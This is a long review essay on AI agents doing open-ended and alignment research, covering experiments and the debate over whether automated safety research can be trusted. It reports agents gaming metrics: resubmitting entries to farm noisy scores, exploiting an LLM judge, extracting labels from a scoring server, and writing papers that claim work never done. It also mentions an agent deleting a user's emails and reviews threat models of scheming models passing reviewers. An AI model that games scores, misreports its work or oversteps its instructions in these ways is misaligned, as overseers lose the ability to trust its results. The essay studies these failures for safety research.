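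The best score rose in steady steps. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the workers had stayed focused and done valuable work, but the check-ins showed slightly less orderly behavior. One worker stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor's. Another decided that the public evaluation was uninformative and optimized directly for the leaderboard metric. A third concluded that the differences between top submissions were mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries in a row.

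Arcadia calls this last tactic lottery-farming. As an invented example, suppose a method's true score is 70 and each evaluation adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten identical submissions will then average about 73. The leaderboard kept each worker's best result, so the worker could raise its score by resubmitting, without improving the method. It disclosed this in its check-in and attributed the behaviour to a rule under which the "finalist takes the best draw". Chen and colleagues had found agents doing the same thing. Averaging repeated submissions or scoring the finalists again on fresh data would remove most of the incentive.

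Arcadia considers these lapses small, and they did not spoil the result. The researchers worry more that someone who understood the task well had missed them.

### A score that reached its maximum at once

In another run, the workers had to train a behaviour into a model so that it would last through further training, without damaging the model's general abilities. The system put each submitted model through a fixed round of further training, then measured the behaviour and the general abilities.

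The researchers had accidentally made the test too easy. Submissions reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so the leaderboard could no longer show improvement. The workers noticed this and built harder tests, though nobody had told them to. They improved their methods against the harder tests and ended up with one that worked. Arcadia calls this by far its most successful run.

The result surprised the researchers, so they repeated the run with one fewer worker and everything else the same. The workers in the second run also concluded that the metric could no longer measure progress, built stronger tests and tried much the same strategies.

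### An essay with a language model as judge

The third task had no obvious measure of success. Workers had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude has opinions about AI safety that researchers absorb by working with it. Language models scored each draft on several criteria. This went badly, as Arcadia's researchers had expected.

The researchers had hoped that the workers would gradually add evidence and improve the argument. After about 150 submissions, little had changed in the essay except the wording and sentence order. The workers had studied the judges almost from the start and found them erratic. One noted that the same content had scored 5.75 once and 3.0 another time, a gap of more than half the range of scores across the drafts. All of the workers then resubmitted the same text and waited for a lucky score.

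The researchers tried to intervene three times while the run was going on:

- They left comments asking the workers to try new things. The workers made slightly larger changes to the phrasing, saw no gain, and went back to resubmitting.
- They changed the weights in the score. The workers worked out that half of it now came from a model that debated the essay, ran debates on models of their own, decided that this part was noisy too, and went back to resubmitting.
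- They supplied a draft that the human researcher had been writing separately. The workers submitted it, saw that it scored poorly, and dropped it.

The original prompt told the workers to maximise the score, and they followed it even when later instructions to do good science conflicted with it. If the researcher's draft, their own idea of a good essay, scored badly, then raising the score was probably not moving the workers towards what the researcher wanted. More careful scoring would have fixed the noise but not this mismatch.

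A rerun used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5 and lasted 16 hours, up from six, without intervention from the researchers. The workers farmed the judge again. Both runs also settled on the same main piece of evidence, Claude's share of the code contributions to Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, although nobody had suggested it. Wen and colleagues saw the same convergence among copies of one model, but here it happened across two different Claude models that could not read each other's work.

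The human researcher had judged the rerun a complete failure, but the check-ins showed some stretches of real work. After one worker restarted with a fresh context, it began collecting data from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work, instead of resubmitting its rivals' drafts. Fresh starts also helped Farahbakhsh and colleagues' agents, but this worker went back to chasing the score once it lost first place on the leaderboard.

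Arcadia's researchers caution that the task fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for one side of an argument, so the workers may have inferred that misrepresentation was acceptable.

### Whether losing the score freed the agents

Arcadia's researchers think the workers with the exhausted metric did well because they couldn't pursue the letter of the task and so were free to pursue its spirit. More generally, they say their best runs are those in which the models do not prioritise hill-climbing.

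Some evidence supports this. The lottery-farming worker in the concepts run said it would have stopped sooner without the competition. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, an early research update, also suggests that expecting a grade can change behaviour. The researchers altered the internal activity of one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, in the direction associated with automatic grading, and it did worse on several safety tests, including ones for reward hacking. Steering it towards expecting a human grader had the opposite effect. They are fairly confident of the results but unsure how to interpret them. This evidence loosely fits the Arcadia case, where the workers with the exhausted metric still had an automatic grader and a leaderboard.

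I would not put much weight on Arcadia's explanation yet, partly because those workers did not stop hill-climbing.

The workers now chose the score themselves, and they chose well. They built harder tests and then improved their results on them.

The workers may have chosen well because the task made it easy. A behaviour either survives a harsher round of training or it doesn't, so a worker who needs a better test knows roughly how to build one. It is much less obvious how to build a harder test for an essay.

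Neither leaderboard still showed the workers whether their work was improving, but the two also differed in what they rewarded. A lucky draw could still put an essay in first place, while in the other run the top score could not be beaten. Gaming could therefore still improve a worker's rank in the essay run but not in the other, which might explain the difference without any appeal to the spirit of the task.

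The rerun can't separate these explanations. It shows that similar workers do similar things, but only on one task. A better test would be to hide the leaderboard in the other two tasks. If the essay workers then collected evidence, Arcadia's reading would look much stronger. But they might just stop early, as Earle and colleagues' image-breeding agents did when they could decide when to publish.

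### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. In their "shadow evaluation," an agent gets the central question of a good paper, researches it, and writes its own paper. The original paper isn't yet public, so the agent can't look up the answer. The original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

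They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first is about whether language models' personas, meaning their stable patterns of behaviour, can be measured and controlled as positions in a space of traits by changing the models' weights. The second is about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. Its goal is a detector that raises an alarm when such a model becomes less accurate on new, unlabelled data, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

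Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents. It had $3,000 of model use, money for graphics processors, its own computer and open access to the web. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six. They stepped in two other times, once to fix a bug in OpenClaw and once to ask for a more readable draft.

A separate agent could also review the finished paper on a NeurIPS form, and the main agent could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. Agents in pilot runs had rushed the early stage, so the instructions set aside 48 hours for exploration before any writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

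The original authors rejected both papers.

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Share of model budget used | Just over a third | About 40% |

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results, though nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

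### Why the papers failed

The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector could get an advantage from the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy", since a few failed signals don't show that every signal would fail. He also found that the detector the agent recommended instead largely repeated published work.

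The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. It hand-picked five traits, such as formal and cheerful, trained models on text typical of each trait, and measured success mainly by counting words typical of it. The reviewer, David Africa, called this measure weak and potentially circular. The agent's headline claim was that changing a model's weights controls personas better than changing its internal activity, but this advantage disappeared when the agent gave both methods the same training budget.

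According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents in both cases started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data, dropped it when the result was poor, and moved on to something more modest. Repeating this left them with the weakest idea. This is much like the hill-climber throwing away the half-finished chatbot at 55, except that quick experiments of their own, not a benchmark score, misled the agents.

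The agents' AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of self-review, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never abandoned an approach and started over, although they could have started a fresh subagent at any time. When one outside tool gave an early draft a favorable review, both agents gave that review too much weight.

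The reviews had faults too. They listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones and usually recommended "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. Since both papers were bad, the reviews don't show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected every paper.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Some of their collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. The task may have encouraged early settling, because the agents had to submit a paper and had no option to report failure.

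To check that the model and framework hadn't caused the earlier problems, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It used data with a real shift, while the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, it contributed nothing new, and it also ended with a negative finding.

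Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. They published the reviews, and the agent's logs for the personas question, so that others can check. They have not released the TabPFN logs because the original paper on that question is not yet public. The written reviews are specific enough that bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections, though it could have lowered the scores a little.

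### A score, a judge, or judgement

| Run | Score during the work | Who or what assessed it | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia, made-up concepts | Accurate but noisy | The score, then a researcher | A guard against repeat submissions |
| Arcadia, lasting behaviour | At its maximum from the start | Tests that the workers built | A score with room to rise |
| Arcadia, essay | Noisy and off target | Language models | A reliable judge |
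| Kirgis and colleagues | None | AI reviewers, then the original authors | Judgement about what to do with criticism |

The essay workers and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study both used feedback from language models badly. The essay workers tried to raise their score, while the other agents tried to answer the criticisms. The essay workers were competing on a leaderboard that kept their best score, whereas the other agents each had one paper to hand in. That may be why the other agents didn't keep resubmitting drafts until a reviewer liked one, but nobody has tested this.

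*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether better criteria solve the problem. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed what each would have to establish to succeed. The agents saw all of these conditions in advance. About half of the questions, such as where a method breaks down, had no single metric to improve. Nine agents wrote 135 papers with no time limit, and none of the papers met every condition.

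Of the 135 papers, 114 failed on integrity, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. This is much worse than what Kirgis and colleagues found, partly because a single failed item on the integrity checklist was enough to fail a paper. Newer models also did better. GPT-6 Astra passed on integrity 11 times out of 15, though it was also the automated judge. Still, Lee and colleagues saw familiar weaknesses in the agents' logs, including lenient checking of their own work and too little backtracking.

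Du and Chung worry that agents without a score will drift towards questions that are easy to answer. The reviews in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) fit that worry. Two AI models reviewed five papers by agents that picked their own questions, and rated them fairly high for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) but low for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. The ratings are rough because only AI models did the reviewing.

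## The dispute over alignment research that has no reliable score

The weak papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents did little harm because people who had spent months on the same questions read and rejected them. Alignment research won't always have such readers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers who take this problem seriously disagree about the remedy. Some want better scores for agents to raise, some want agents to be able to redefine the problems they work on, and some warn that such freedom makes a system harder to predict and check.

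### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and proxies

Bowkis and colleagues take Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks and treat it as a spectrum. Proving a theorem is at the crisp end, and deciding what a research paper implies is towards the fuzzy end.

Fuzzy tasks cause little trouble when people can judge the results reliably. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily, so they can supervise a system that looks for them. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise. One of their historical examples is the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, despite a lack of evidence.

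Many alignment research tasks have no reliable score because nobody can directly measure whether a powerful model is aligned. A researcher who wants a more capable model trains one, tests it on a benchmark, changes the training and tests again. For alignment, the equivalent test would be to give a powerful model the chance to do serious damage and see whether it takes it. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers measure proxies, such as a model's answers to honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or the behaviour of weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the powerful model, and that judgement is fuzzy.

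Work that looks well defined also requires such judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what scenarios to build and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

Bowkis and colleagues count steering a whole body of research as another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. It requires deciding which directions deserve more resources and whether the research is broad enough. Idea entropy only partly helps with judging breadth, because it can't reveal a family of methods missing from the list of categories. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people steered by handing out vague directions, and within days the score showed which ones had worked. On a problem without a score, they would have no way to tell whether they had steered well.

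### How errors get past reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which each generation of agents must do research that yields an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They assume that the present agents aren't scheming, and they set aside research that simply fails, because people would then know that they had no solution. They worry about research that looks sound but contains serious errors.

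People make errors too, but developers train AI agents partly on human approval, and that changes which errors remain. Suppose that an agent makes 200 mistakes, half of a kind that reviewers catch nine times in ten and half of a kind they catch one time in ten. Training then removes every mistake that the reviewers caught. (The figures are invented.)

| | Easy to spot | Hard to spot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
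| Mistakes before training | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Caught in the first review | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Mistakes after training | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Caught in the second review | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The agent now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers find only 18 of them, down from 100, so the agent looks far more careful than it is. Nine in ten of the remaining mistakes are the kind reviewers miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to a model that it is being tested. Later agents might also use arguments that people can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors by current models are still fairly easy to catch. Their evidence of current problems includes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent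 of impossible coding tasks. That finding doesn't show that errors are moving to where reviewers don't look, which remains a prediction.

Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later work exposes it. Experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity eventually led physicists to give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues note that this correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test with confidence. In alignment, a mistake could be exposed by the release of a misaligned system, and by then it might be too late to go back.

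This argument is strongest for the decision to release a powerful model. Researchers can still make and correct many mistakes on weaker models, where a failure does little harm, as they did in both Anthropic experiments. But they can't use weaker models to test whether their conclusions still hold for a strong one.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment if they share a weak point. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies look for signs of it. Each study has a 90 per cent chance of a reassuring result if the model isn't scheming and a 30 per cent chance if it is. If all ten results are reassuring and the studies are independent, the odds against scheming are 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1.

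Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every study as easily as any other model does. The probability of ten reassuring results is then

not scheming: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

scheming: 0.9 · 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 · 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

The chance that the model is scheming is 0.035 / (0.35 + 0.035), or about 9 per cent. Another ninety reassuring studies based on the same theory would leave it at 9 per cent. (These figures are invented too, but Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example of ten papers with a shared assumption.)

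They expect automated research to make this worse, because similar agents would produce many more papers, with connections that are harder to trace. This is plausible, since the agents in both Anthropic experiments converged on a few methods. If agents also converge on the same assumptions, a hundred of their studies may provide little more evidence than one.

### Which alignment research people can evaluate

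The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, mainly because he thinks people can evaluate a large part of alignment research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it:

- In "number go up" research, people ask whether a metric improved. Both Anthropic experiments were of this kind.
- In normal science, such as biology, people ask whether an experiment was sound, what the result means and what it predicts. There is no single number, but new experiments keep testing the answers.
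- In conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can only think and argue, because no experiment or proof settles the matter by the time they need a verdict.

Carlsmith classifies research by how people check it, regardless of how much insight it took. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments.

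Much alignment research is normal science by this test. Researchers can look inside a model, change it and repeat an experiment within hours, which few biologists can do. The questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents were also normal science. The agents did badly, but the reviewers could say specifically what was wrong, so the agents' work could be evaluated without a score.

Carlsmith hopes that agents could do a great deal of this checkable research and use it to make the rest checkable. In one experiment he suggests, researchers keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help. If a method of supervision lets them tell good answers from bad, that is evidence that the method might also work where nobody knows the answer.

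He also points out that people can evaluate how a piece of work was produced as well as the work itself. A detective who can't verify an alibi may still believe it because the suspect seems incapable of inventing so many consistent details. With AI, this means studying how a model behaves across many situations and what happens inside it.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They discuss training agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the agents would then be good at designing new ones. But that training can't be better than the tests it relies on, and nobody can measure how well the skill carries over to a task that can't be graded. Carlsmith agrees that a safety assessment is partly conceptual work. He is "cautiously optimistic" that building a trustworthy automated researcher doesn't require a major conceptual advance of a kind nobody can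 check, though he presents this as a judgement that could be wrong.

### Building better metrics

If human judgement is the problem, one answer is to rely on it less. Wen and colleagues lean this way, since they expect the design of good evaluations to become the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues present their work on ten alignment failures as a relatively safe kind of automation in Bowkis and colleagues' own terms, because a benchmark rather than a fallible person decides whether a method works.

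This moves the fuzzy judgement into the design of the test, where people can take care over it. But Wen and colleagues designed their test carefully, and none of them predicted how their agents would get round it. On the maths questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On the coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by separately changing their answers to the five questions they were least sure about and checking whether the score went up. A limit on submissions stopped such tricks only when it was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

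Separate test data would have exposed the stolen labels, but not all of the other tricks. Some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on Wen and colleagues' second test, because its different or harder questions contained the same patterns. Anthropic therefore wants tests on new datasets and people to inspect both the agents' results and their methods.

Benchmarks also miss failures that are rare or that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9 on it, so that there was room to improve. Where the score is the share of good answers, that rules out any failure that occurs in less than a tenth of cases. Their benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each. If a model did something terrible once in every thousand conversations, a test of 200 conversations would miss it about 82 per cent of the time. The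 rule made sense for their experiment, and they list unknown and rare failures among the limits of the approach. They also mention failures that may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each evaluation slow and expensive.

In the online discussion of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, someone who tests physical AI systems makes a reasonable case that people can add a benchmark after they discover a failure. Engineers in that field measure which situations their tests have covered, search for missing kinds of situation, and turn each failure they find into a routine check. Doing the same in alignment research could make the part that can't be supervised smaller than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. But it wouldn't help researchers decide whether a test is relevant to alignment, and no amount of coverage would prove that they had found every kind of situation.

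Agents may eventually design the metrics as well. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a hidden flaw in a metric would then pass into every later study that optimises it. Arcadia's workers built good tests for themselves, but their task made this easy.

### When the problem itself is badly framed

Another reply to the paper is that better benchmarks can't fix a badly framed problem. Its main example is the Gaussian copula, a formula that analysts used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. They estimated how likely the loans were to default together using data from a period in which house prices had only risen. Each model was right for that period, but the combined position was disastrous when prices fell. Holding back some data to test the models probably wouldn't have helped, because that data wouldn't have included a fall in prices either. The rising prices play the same role as the shared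 theory in the calculation with ten studies.

The other example is cockpit automation in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers tested autopilots thoroughly against their specifications, but aircraft still flew into the ground while the autopilot worked as specified. Human-factors researchers from outside that field had to introduce ideas such as mode confusion, in which pilots lose track of what the automation is doing. The reply concludes that automated alignment research must be able to reformulate its own problems, and that science normally does this in part by bringing in people with other perspectives.

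Like the Skull and the vacuum tubes, these examples were chosen in hindsight, but they do show that a fixed test can't reveal problems with a question it leaves out. It is less clear that giving agents more freedom would lead them to ask the missing question. Crashes and financial losses made these two errors obvious, and alignment researchers are trying to avoid discovering errors through that kind of harm.

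Agents have so far done poorly at reframing questions. Arcadia's workers replaced a test that was too easy with a harder one of the same kind, which was useful but did not change the question. Kirgis and colleagues' TabPFN agent did reframe its question, but only to argue that the kind of detector it had failed to build was impossible. Agents that are free to reformulate a problem will sometimes do so to remove the hard part. People from other fields, or at least models with different training, seem more likely than copies of one model to notice a badly framed question.

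### Open-ended systems and prediction

Clune and Lehman, who are among the strongest advocates of open-ended search, have also worried about its safety. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether anyone can control a creative system without spoiling its creativity. They separate what the designer wants from what the search rewards. These are close in an ordinary search, since someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that might lead to something good, as a government does when it writes the rules of an economy. The search is harder to steer because the designer's influence is indirect.

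Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control, which shows how far a search's results can drift from what it rewards. Ecoffet and colleagues don't regret this, because they think much of what people value comes from having outgrown evolution's incentives. But a designer who hopes for a similarly good outcome is taking a risk. Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether such a process can be steered. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia devastated wildlife and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve. The foxes are weak evidence about open-ended search, since the breeders selected for one definite trait.

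Hughes and colleagues also argue that undirected open-endedness could produce dangerous knowledge, especially if the system acts on its discoveries immediately. They describe open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration and suggest borrowing methods that keep other exploring systems from taking harmful actions.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, try to derive the problem from Hughes and colleagues' definition. A system that is novel in that sense will always go on to produce results that are harder to predict, so a safety check at one moment can't guarantee that everything it produces later is safe.

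This is a good argument against checking an open-ended system only once. It is a weaker argument that the system is dangerous, because a surprising result needn't be harmful. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what the system produces, which supports the continued oversight that Sheth and colleagues recommend. Some of their practical evidence doesn't involve open-ended search. In one case, an AI agent doing an ordinary task began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first.

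They also suggest that a fixed reward makes behaviour easier to predict. That is probably true in general, but Wen and colleagues' agents surprised the researchers despite having a fixed score.

In automated alignment research, people can give an agent freedom to choose ideas without giving it freedom to act. An agent that trains small models can try very strange ideas at little risk if its environment really is sealed. This separation fails when the agent produces a model that people may release, because the results of its search can then leave the environment.

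### Who decides what is interesting

A search without a score still needs a way to choose what to do next. Researchers have tried models of interestingness, which use an AI model in place of human judgement of what is new and worthwhile. Sheth and colleagues list this as a risk because the model's judgement may not match what people value and may favour results that are new but misleading or trivial. The model is another proxy, and an agent can learn to exploit it.

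Chen and colleagues' novelty filter, which had mixed results in the safety audit, is a small example. It measured surprise, so there was no reason to expect it to find important ideas.

Human judgment isn't an easy substitute for a reliable score. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so an instruction to match the best human experts leaves unclear which experts to match. Human judgment also takes a lot of people's attention. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model on human preferences to guide the search, which would take less of that attention but would again rely on a proxy.

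A poor judge that only selects ideas for testing, as Chen and colleagues' filter did, wastes experiments and misses good ideas. If it also decides which results count as progress, its mistakes end up in the conclusions. On a fuzzy problem, the two jobs are hard to separate because the choice of questions determines what evidence exists. A large body of research could look very reassuring even though none of it examined the worst failures.

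Researchers should be able to test such judges, at least roughly. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from research projects completed after the agents' training cutoff, and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. Researchers could use the same material to ask a judge which of several early directions would succeed. These records cover only directions that somebody tried, and published papers leave out most failures. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every dead end by default, so the logs may become better material for this than human papers.

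### More research than people can read

Agents with more freedom also give people more to check. Chen and colleagues report that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them, even with a score to rank them. They made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training the model, then froze the paper so that the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result. A separate model rejected the paper if it didn't match the code. A person can therefore understand one method fairly quickly, but someone still has to choose which of the 1,601 methods to read about.

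Wen and colleagues say that checking their agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest training agents to be understandable as well.

Another reader of Bowkis and colleagues' paper thinks it exaggerates the danger of false confidence, because people who know that AI research is unreliable will trust it less. They might treat millions of AI papers like thousands of human ones, and the main harm would then be wasted work. That seems right for a careful reader with time, but it is less reassuring about a company that wants to release a model and can point to a thousand favourable studies. Readers would also have to know how much to discount the studies, which in the ten-study example depended entirely on the chance that the shared theory was wrong.

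Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies that contain its findings. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the collection's conclusions, and better predictions would earn a higher score. People would have much less to read and fewer connections between studies to untangle. But the score measures faithfulness to the original papers, so the new studies could get a perfect score while repeating an error that all of those papers share.
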